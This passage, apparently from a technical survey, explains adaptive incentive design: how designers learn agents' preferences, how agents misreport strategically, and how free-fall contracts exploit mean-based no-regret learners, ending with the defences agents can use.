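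Ma and colleagues show that a designer can estimate the gradient of its own objective from the agent's observed policy, without learning the agent's rewards. They tested the method on a small system with random transitions and on a grid world. The incentives the method finds are only locally optimal.

The variation in the data here comes from the agent's own randomness. If the agent chose B about once every 10,000 rounds, the designer would need a very long record to estimate how often it chooses B, and therefore to estimate the effect of a payment.

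### When the designer has to create the variation

When an agent responds without randomness, the designer has to create variation by changing the incentive. The factory from before, for example, needs a tax of 3 to cut its emissions from 4 tonnes to 1. The designer knows that emissions fall in a straight line as the tax rises, but not where the line starts or how steep it is.

If the designer always charges a tax of 2, it always sees the factory emit 2 tonnes. A factory that emits 3 tonnes untaxed and cuts half a tonne per unit of tax would also emit 2 tonnes, but would need a tax of 4 to reach the target. The designer can't tell these factories apart, however long it watches, unless it tries another tax. But once it has found the right tax and keeps charging it, it again has no variation to learn from.

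Control theorists measure variation with a matrix that adds up the information from each response. If $x_\tau$ is the factory's emissions in round $\tau$, then for a straight-line response the matrix is

$$M_t = \sum_{\tau\le t} \xi_\tau \xi_\tau^\top, \qquad \xi_\tau = (1,\, x_\tau)^\top$$

Its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_t$, measures how much the designer has learned about whatever it knows least well. It is zero if emissions never change, and grows in proportion to $t$ if they keep alternating between 1 and 3 tonnes. Many older methods require this proportional growth, which control theorists call *persistent excitation*. The designer must then experiment at a constant rate forever, so its average regret does not shrink to zero.

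*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) requires much less. The paper fits each agent's preferences by least squares and proves that the squared error is at most of order $\log t/\lambda_t$, so the estimate converges as long as $\lambda_t$ grows faster than $\log t$. The designer sets a target for $\lambda_t$ that grows as $t^\gamma\log t$, with $2/3 \le \gamma < 1$, and switches between charging random amounts to gain information and charging the amount that its current estimate implies.

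Random charges can be large enough to push an agent to the limit of what it can do. A factory that shuts down at a tax of 4 does the same at a tax of 6, so the designer leaves such responses out of the fit. The sum of squared distances between the agents' actions and the desired ones grows as $t^\gamma\log t$, so the average distance goes to zero.

These guarantees assume that measurement errors affect the designer's record of the charge and are independent of the agents' actions. This assumption fails if, for example, a factory's emissions also change with the weather, and least squares then gives a biased estimate however much data the designer collects.

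### Several agents, and a state they share

*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) corrects this bias by taking repeated samples, and shows that the convergence rates stay the same if the agents have a wide enough range of actions. It also lets each agent's costs depend on what the others do, provided every set of charges leads to exactly one equilibrium. The estimation error shrinks as $t^{-1/2}$, and the sum of squared shortfalls in social cost grows as $t^{1/2}\log t$.

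The designer charges each agent a fixed rate per unit of its action, plus or minus a constant. The constant doesn't affect what the agent does, but it lets the designer choose how much the agent pays or receives overall. For instance, the designer could tax the factory 3 per tonne and refund 3, so that the factory pays nothing overall when it emits 1 tonne. The constant matters if the social cost depends on payments as well as actions. The charging rule described earlier, which needs no knowledge of preferences, is meant for goals that depend only on actions.

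When agents affect one another, the designer needs enough variation in their joint behaviour and has much more to estimate. With ten such agents, if each one's marginal cost includes terms up to the second degree, the designer has to learn 66 numbers per agent.

In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, the agents also share a state that changes over time, such as the pollution in a lake between several countries. They interact in seasons, and at the start of each one the designer announces payments that depend on the state and on each agent's actions. The agents then play the equilibrium for the whole season, and the designer sees a noisy record of what happened.

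A country that emits little might find it cheap to cut emissions, or it might care a lot about clean water. To tell which, the designer needs to see how the country behaves when the lake is cleaner and when it is dirtier. The designer can't set the pollution level directly, but it can change the payments, which shifts the equilibrium and therefore the pollution in the lake. The researchers prove that small random changes to the payments produce enough variation in pollution, even if the changes shrink over time. The average shortfall in social cost and the average gap between taxes collected and subsidies paid both approach zero.

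In these three control-theory papers, the agents immediately play their best action or equilibrium, so only the designer is learning. Real factories would take time to adjust, and a designer that treated their first response as final would misjudge what they want.

### Why an agent might refuse a good offer

Every method so far also assumes that the agents' choices are sincere. Dogan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that knows how the designer learns can earn more by consistently acting as if its rewards were different. The agent in the first example could act as if it needed 0.60 for B instead of 0.37. Because its choices would be consistent, the designer could not detect the pretence. The agent could feign any threshold below 0.70, above which the designer would prefer to settle for A.

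Suppose the designer makes a single test offer of 0.5. If the agent accepts, the designer pays 0.4 from then on, and if it refuses, 0.6. An agent with a threshold of 0.37 loses 0.13 now by refusing, but gets 0.2 more in every later round. If it discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per round, like the prisoner's dilemma player who held out for a bigger bonus, the higher payments are worth 1.8 today. So it refuses, and the designer ends up paying 0.6 when 0.4 would have been enough, even though each step of the designer's search was logically sound.

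The delay that Haghtalab and colleagues propose removes most of this temptation. If the answer affects payments only after $D$ rounds, refusing gains the agent

$$0.2\times\frac{0.9^D}{1-0.9} = 2\times 0.9^D$$

With a delay of 26 rounds, this falls below 0.13, and the agent accepts. The agent still lies when an offer is barely above its threshold, because it loses very little by refusing. Even with a delay of 50 rounds, it would refuse an offer of 0.375. But with that delay, the designer can trust any answer to an offer more than about 0.01 from the threshold.

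*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) uses delay in a much harder problem. In each round, the agent has a new random private type, which the designer asks it to report. The agent may lie, and it also takes an action that the designer can't see. The designer observes only the report and its own reward, and knows neither side's reward function.

The method combines delay with two other ideas:

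- **Tests based on reports.** The designer doesn't use payments to measure rewards here, and doubling all of an agent's rewards wouldn't change its choices. Only the direction of each type's reward vector matters, which the designer can describe by angles. It divides the possible angles into sectors, offers options for which agents in different sectors would report different types, and narrows the range much as in the search for a payment. A matching step then assembles the angles into a full reward vector for each type.
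- **Caution about the agent.** The designer assumes its own rewards are as high as the data allow, which encourages it to explore. But it chooses only rules that the agent would follow under every reward function that still fits the data.

Regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. Wu and colleagues attribute this rate to the agent's reports of its type, because designers that learn general contracts without them can face regret that grows almost in proportion to $T$. The reports help as long as the delay makes lying unprofitable.

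How long the designer has to wait depends on how impatient the agent is. If the agent in the example values each round at 0.99 times the one before, the designer has to wait about 500 rounds instead of 26. If the agent values all rounds equally, no delay that is short compared with the whole interaction will stop it from lying.

### Limits on manipulation

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study such a patient agent. The agent has a private type $\zeta$, and the designer bases its incentive on an estimate $z$ of that type. The agent knows how the designer forms its estimates. For one set of values that the researchers use, the agent's cost in each round is, apart from a constant,

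$$\tfrac{13}{9}\,m^2 + \tfrac{1}{13}\,(z-3\zeta)^2$$

Here $m$ is how far the agent departs from its immediate best response. An agent of type 1 therefore wants the designer to believe its type is 3, but has to distort its behaviour to create that belief.

The designer can't solve this by analysing the data better. If an agent of type 1 shifts its action by 0.046 in every round, it produces exactly the same data as a sincere agent of type 1.1, so any learning rule that correctly identifies the sincere agent will be wrong about the imitator. The imitator benefits because the shift lowers its payoff by about 0.003 per round, while the designer's wrong belief raises it by 0.03.

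Güçlü and colleagues therefore ask what happens if the agent's total manipulation is limited. Let $C_T$ be a bound on the expected sum of the $m^2$ costs over $T$ rounds. They prove that the lowest regret the designer can guarantee is of order

$$\max\{\log T,\; \min\{C_T,\, T\}\}$$

If the agent has a fixed budget for manipulation, regret grows only logarithmically. With a budget of $\sqrt T$, regret grows as $\sqrt T$, so average regret still goes to zero. If the agent can make a small distortion in every round, as the imitator does, average regret never goes to zero. A simple rule that averages all past observations achieves the best possible order of regret without the designer knowing the budget.

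However, the budget is an assumption about the agent that the designer can't enforce. The imitator gains ten times what it loses through distortion, so that loss isn't enough to keep manipulation down. In practice, something outside the model would have to limit manipulation, such as audits or a rule that the agent must justify unusual choices.

Manipulation can help a designer that learns badly. Güçlü and colleagues give the example of a rule that uses only the latest observation and underestimates the agent's type by about half on average. The agent wants the designer to think its type is larger, so a small manipulation budget moves the estimate closer to the truth. This lowers average regret only from 0.1461 to 0.1457, and larger budgets raise it again. If the designer averaged its observations without this bias, and the agent spread the same small budget evenly over the rounds, average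 regret would settle at about 0.0005.

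## Can a designer exploit the way agents learn?

An agent can hold out for better terms if it knows how the designer learns. A designer can also exploit the way an agent learns. Some agents judge an action by everything it has earned in the past, so a designer can pay such an agent well for a while, then stop paying and still get work out of the agent.

These agents are *mean-based* learners. Let $\sigma_a$ be the total that action $a$ would have earned over all rounds so far. A learner is mean-based if it picks an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that action's total is more than $\gamma T$ behind another's, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\gamma$ tends to zero as $T$ grows. The natural policy gradient with a suitable step size $\eta$ is mean-based because it makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{\eta\sigma_a}$. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*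 (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) lists several other popular no-regret algorithms that are mean-based.

### Half the rounds for free

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one agent and three actions. A successful project is worth 1 to the designer. The designer sees only whether the project succeeded, and pays the agent if it did.

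| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success | Agent's payoff if success pays 2/3 | Agent's payoff if success pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half effort | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | −1/2 |

A payment just over 1/3 is enough to get half effort, and the designer keeps $\tfrac12\times\tfrac23=\tfrac13$ per round. A payment just over 2/3 gets full effort and again leaves the designer 1/3, the most it can earn with any fixed payment.

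Now suppose the interaction lasts 1,200 rounds and the agent is mean-based. The designer pays slightly over 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing afterwards. The table shows the total each action would have earned the agent by then, ignoring the small excess over 2/3.

| After round | Idle | Half effort | Full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

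During the first half, the small excess keeps full effort slightly ahead, so the agent chooses it. When the payments stop, full effort loses 1/2 per round and half effort only 1/6, so the agent soon switches to half effort. It now loses 1/6 per round and would do better to idle. But half effort built up a total of 100 while the designer was paying, which takes another 600 rounds to fall to zero. At round 900, a natural policy gradient learner with these totals and a step size of 0.1 would still work without pay about 99% of the time.

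The designer earns 200 in the first half and 300 in the second. That averages 5/12 per round, a quarter more than the designer would earn with the best fixed payment. The agent earns 100 and then loses it, ending with about nothing.

The plan is risky if the designer has misjudged the agent. An agent that stopped working as soon as the payments stopped would keep its 100 and leave the designer with 200, half of what the designer would have earned with a fixed payment.

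### Regret and swap regret

The agent in this example has no regret in the usual sense. It earned zero in total, and no single action would have earned more over the 1,200 rounds. The no-regret guarantee means the agent can't end up much worse off than if it had always idled, but it can still work unpaid for half the time.

*Swap regret* is a stricter measure. It allows a different replacement for each action the agent used:

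$$\mathrm{SwapReg}(T) = \max_{\varphi} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u^t(\varphi(a^t)) - u^t(a^t)\big]$$

Here $a^t$ is the agent's action in round $t$, $u^t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in that round, and $\varphi$ assigns a replacement to every action. Ordinary regret covers only those $\varphi$ that replace every action with the same one. In the example, the agent would have earned 100 more by keeping its full effort and replacing each half effort with idling. In general its swap regret is $T/12$, so the average per round stays at $1/12$ however long the interaction lasts.

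A *no-swap-regret* learner is one whose average swap regret tends to zero. Deng and colleagues prove that a designer cannot earn noticeably more from such a learner than it would by offering its best fixed terms. This is because low swap regret means that, over all the rounds in which the agent chose half effort, half effort was close to its best reply to the designer's average offer. The designer could therefore have made that average offer in each of those rounds and got the same behaviour. The same holds for every other action.

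An agent with only two actions is also safe. The only ways to replace its actions are to always use the first, always use the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains, so low ordinary regret implies low swap regret. The example needs a third action because the agent has to move from full effort to half effort when it would do better to idle.

### Why the designer stops paying altogether

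A mean-based agent behaves as if the designer were offering the average of all its past payments. That average is 2/3 after 600 rounds, falls to 4/9 by round 900 and reaches 1/3 at round 1,200, when the agent becomes indifferent between half effort and idling. Guruganesh and colleagues call this plan a *free-fall contract* because the agent drops to successively lower-effort actions once the payments stop.

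They prove that no other plan does better against mean-based agents when the designer uses *linear* contracts, which pay the agent a share of whatever the project earns. The result covers every project that either succeeds or fails. The proof starts with an arbitrary sequence of payments and rearranges it step by step without lowering the designer's profit. The main step is to make payments earlier. A payment affects the average as soon as it is made, so an earlier payment keeps the agent at a more productive action for longer. Once every payment is as early as possible, the designer pays at a constant rate and then stops paying.

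The best free-fall contract is also easy to compute. It starts at a payment where the agent is indifferent between two actions and ends when the average payment reaches another such point, or the same one, so the designer only has to check each pair of these points.

The result extends to projects with many outcomes if the designer fixes a schedule of payments and only scales it up or down. If the designer can change each outcome's payment separately, free fall may not be optimal. In one case with four actions and four outcomes, Guruganesh and colleagues show that the best free-fall contract earns the designer at most 0.753 per round, while another plan earns at least 0.764. They leave open whether any algorithm can find the best plan in general.

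A designer can exploit a mean-based learner without payments too. In this game from Deng and colleagues, the designer picks a row and the agent picks a column. Each cell lists the designer's payoff first, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, $\epsilon$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the designer commits to a fixed mixture, it gets at most 0. It would need to play Bottom more than half the time to profit from Right, but the agent would then choose Middle. The designer can do better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. In the first half, the agent learns to play Left, and the designer gets 0. In the second half, Left quickly falls behind Right, and Middle has not yet made up its losses from the first half. The agent therefore plays Right almost until the end,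 so the designer gets 2 per round in the second half and averages 1 over the whole game.

### Exploitation, or a better deal for both?

How much the agent loses in the first example depends on the alternative contract. A fixed payment of 2/3 would have earned it 200 over 1,200 rounds. A fixed payment of 1/3, which is just as good for the designer, would have earned it nothing, the same as the free-fall contract.

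In other cases both sides gain. Suppose a success is worth 40 to the designer, and the agent has three ways to work. Light effort costs 1 and succeeds 25% of the time, medium effort costs 7 and succeeds 50% of the time, and full effort costs 23 and always succeeds. To get light effort, the designer has to pay just over 4 for each success, which leaves it about 9 per round on average. Medium effort requires just over 24 and full effort just over 32, and either one leaves the designer about 8. So its best fixed payment is just over 4, and the agent makes a light effort and gets almost nothing.

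The best free-fall contract pays 32 for the first three quarters of the rounds and nothing for the rest. The agent makes a full effort while the designer pays and a medium effort afterwards. The designer's average rises from 9 to 11, since $\tfrac34\times 8+\tfrac14\times 20=11$. The agent's average rises from 0 to 5, since $\tfrac34\times 9-\tfrac14\times 7=5$.

As in the earlier contract example, limited liability stops the designer from charging the agent a fee, so paying enough for full effort leaves too much of the value with the agent. Because the agent keeps working through the unpaid quarter, that quarter acts as a hidden fee.

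A more careful agent would stop working when the payments stopped and would average 6.75 instead of 5, but the designer would then get only 6. If the designer knew it was facing such an agent, it would go back to the fixed payment of 4, and the agent would get nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that cases in which both sides gain still exist after small changes to the payoffs, so they are not rare coincidences. With $n$ actions, total welfare can rise by a factor of order $n$ and the agent's payoff by a factor of order $\log n$.

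The agent exploited here makes a mistake, in that it would always do better to stop once it had these contracts. The designer sometimes offers a generous contract only because it expects that mistake, but the agent can't count on this because the designer picks the plan for its own profit. Guruganesh and colleagues also find many cases in which the agent loses.

Auctions are much worse for the learner. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) summarises a method in which the seller starts with low prices, so that the buyer learns to bid aggressively, and then raises them. The seller can take the entire value of the trade. But the plan that achieves this alternates ordinary auctions with huge charges, so a real seller seems unlikely to use it.

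### The designer has to know when the interaction ends

The free-fall contract in the first example is timed for exactly 1,200 rounds. If the interaction stops at round 600, the designer has earned 200, no more than under a fixed payment. If it continues without payments after round 1,200, the agent idles, and by round 1,500 the designer's average per round has fallen back to 1/3.

The designer could start paying just over 1/3 at round 1,200 to keep the agent working. It would then earn 1/3 per round, the same as under a fixed contract, so its lead over that contract would stay at 100. That lead is 25% of the fixed contract's total earnings after 1,200 rounds, but only 2.5% after 12,000.

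Guruganesh and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Whenever the designer gets more work than it pays for, it uses up some of the effect of its past generosity. For any percentage advantage, no plan, even a randomised one, can guarantee that advantage at every possible end date if the range of dates is wide enough. But if a changing contract can beat a fixed one, some smaller advantage remains possible for any finite range. An employee who might leave at any time is therefore harder to exploit than one on a fixed-term contract.

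### How much a designer can gain or lose

Deng and colleagues also show that a designer can guarantee itself close to its *Stackelberg value* against any no-regret learner. This value is the most it could get by committing to fixed terms against an agent that replies optimally. The designer changes those terms slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly best for the agent. The agent's low regret then limits how often it replies differently, as it did when a small bonus steered the players in the stag hunt. The result requires that none of the agent's actions is redundant. In constant-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the Stackelberg value is also the most a designer can average in the long run.

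Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, calculate how quickly the designer's result approaches that value. Their model covers contracts, Stackelberg games and *Bayesian persuasion*, in which the designer influences the agent by choosing what information to reveal. If $U^*$ is the Stackelberg value, the best average that a designer can guarantee against a no-swap-regret learner lies between

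$$U^* - O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\mathrm{SwapReg}(T)}{T}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad U^* + O\!\left(\tfrac{\mathrm{SwapReg}(T)}{T}\right)$$

If average swap regret is 0.01, the designer might gain on the order of 0.01 but lose on the order of 0.1. In 10% of rounds, an agent with an average loss of 0.01 could be making a choice that is 0.1 worse than the best one. Each of those choices may reduce the agent's payoff a little and the designer's a lot. Lin and Chen show that in some cases the designer can't avoid a loss of this size.

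The upper limit holds only if the agent has no private information. In auctions and other games where the agent has a private type, a designer can sometimes earn much more than $U^*$, even from a no-swap-regret learner.

### Finding the best plan can be intractable

A mean-based agent responds to the total payoff of each action so far, so Deng and colleagues describe the designer's task as steering a point through a space with one coordinate per action. Each region of the space corresponds to one choice by the agent. Linear contracts are a simple case because the agent can only move up or down a single line of actions. In general, the agent's past can affect its choices in far more complicated ways.

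*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly optimal plan against an agent that learns by multiplicative weights, which is the same rule as the natural policy gradient. The proof assumes P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. In the worst case, any efficient algorithm's plan earns the designer at least a fixed amount $c$ less per round than the best plan, even if the designer knows both players' payoffs and the agent's step size.

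The constant $c$ may be very small. The proof builds a game from a version of the travelling-salesman problem in which it is hard to find a route within about 0.2% of the shortest. An earlier result was weaker because it showed only a constant total loss and applied to a learner that doesn't have low regret.

In October 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*. It holds even when the designer may randomise and only has to come close to the best plan without randomisation. Their proof uses the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two directly linked. In the corresponding game, the designer must prepare the agent for each point before profiting from that point. If the designer prepares the agent for two linked points, the agent learns a different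 action that reduces the designer's reward. A very profitable plan would therefore reveal a large set of unlinked points.

In zero-sum games, by contrast, they find that the designer can simply play the best reply to the agent's current behaviour in each round. This earns at least the value of the game, and the agent's regret limits how much better any plan could do.

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that respond only to how often the designer has played each action. It gives exact algorithms for when there are few actions or the agent has a short memory. But if the agent always picks the action that would have done best so far, it is hard to find even a plan that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff.

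These results don't protect agents much. They concern the best possible plan in worst-case games, and a designer may be satisfied with any plan that beats its fixed terms. Assos and colleagues also list efficient methods for auctions, contracts and persuasion, which are the cases a real designer is most likely to face.

### When the designer doesn't know the agent

So far we have assumed that the designer knows what the agent wants. If it doesn't, a mean-based agent's long memory makes this harder to learn. Suppose the designer has paid 0.2 on average over 1,000 rounds and wants to know how the agent would respond to an average of 0.6. Even if it pays 1 in every round, it needs another 1,000 rounds to find out, and the next test of the same kind will take longer. In some games, the number of rounds needed to find a strategy with a payoff close to the Stackelberg value grows exponentially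 with the number of actions.

Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, therefore give the designer an easier goal, which is to find a strategy that small changes can't improve much. The designer shifts its average play gradually, watches for the points where the agent's reply changes, and moves towards whichever neighbouring region gives it a higher payoff. Under conditions that rule out badly behaved games, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game. It still grows exponentially with the precision the designer wants, and the paper proves that no method can avoid this. The resulting strategy may be far from the best one overall, though in some games that model the protection of targets from attack, the two are equally good.

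The designer can also use advice about the agent. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026), this advice is either a simulator of the agent or a prediction of its payoffs. With an accurate simulator, the designer can find a nearly optimal fixed strategy in a polynomial number of interactions with the agent, because it can run most of its tests on the simulator.

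Bad advice is harder to handle. Ideally, the designer would get close to the Stackelberg value when the advice is good and have low regret when it is bad. When the designer and the agent each have two actions, the designer can achieve both goals by testing strategies on either side of the recommended one and checking whether the agent's reply changes between them. Handina and colleagues prove that no method achieves both goals in every game against every no-regret learner. Checking the advice can take about as long as finding a good strategy without it. They also find a method with a weaker guarantee for agents that have low regret over every sufficiently long period. In a simulation of park rangers and poachers, their designer benefited from a correct prediction of the poachers' payoffs and fell back on a safer strategy when the prediction was wrong.

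### How agents can protect themselves

An agent's most direct defence is to use a no-swap-regret algorithm. Researchers know how to build one from an ordinary no-regret algorithm, but it may learn more slowly. For an agent that sees only the results of its own actions, Lin and Chen give bounds of order $\sqrt{nT}$ for regret and $n\sqrt{T}$ for swap regret, where $n$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the number of rounds. The agent may therefore need $n$ times as many rounds to bring its average swap regret down to the level that average regret would reach, which is a large slowdown when it has many actions.

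The agent faces two other disadvantages. It loses the generous contracts that a designer offers only to naive learners, such as the one that earned an average of 5 in the second example. The designer can also find it easier to learn about the agent. Handina and colleagues cite a class of games in which a designer gets close to its Stackelberg value in a polynomial number of rounds against no-swap-regret learners but needs exponentially many against some mean-based ones.

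A simpler defence is for the agent to read the contract. The free-fall contract works because the agent judges half effort by what it earned under earlier payments. An agent that sees that the current payment is zero, and knows what its effort costs, will stop working at once. The contract would not work on the agents that accepted or refused announced payments in the search for hidden preferences. An agent that doesn't know its costs can keep a separate record for each contract it has seen, though it then has to learn about each one from scratch. This defence isn't available when the terms are vague, as in the cases Guruganesh and colleagues have in mind. A new employee, for example, may have to learn from experience how the employer rewards effort.

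Agents can also forget old rounds. If the agent in the first example looked only at the last 100 rounds, the average payment would fall to 1/3 after 50 unpaid rounds, so it would stop working after about 50 rounds instead of 600. But with only 100 results from half effort, its estimate of the chance of success would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, compared with half a point with 10,000 results. If the agent instead erased all its records every 100 rounds, it would gain little, because the designer could predict when this would happen and pay only during the first half of each period.

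An agent can limit smaller losses by learning at the right speed. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies zero-sum games, in which a designer's gain over the value of the game cannot grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. The designer can still gain an amount of order $1/\eta$ while the agent discovers which actions are bad, where $\eta$ is the agent's step size. It can also gain an amount of order $\eta T$ by repeatedly changing its own strategy and exploiting the agent's delayed reactions. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, a step size of 0.1 gives the designer 10 from the first source and 1,000 from the second, while a step size of 0.01 gives it 100 from each. The agent does best with a step size proportional to $T^{-1/2}$, which still leaves the designer a total gain of order $\sqrt T$.

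Noise and a falling step size only partly protect the agent. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* that if the agent's records contain random errors and it learns more slowly over time, a designer that sticks to one strategy typically gains no more than a constant amount in total. But a designer that knows the agent's learning rule and keeps adjusting its play can still gain an amount of order $\sqrt T$ in many games, even though it never sees the errors.
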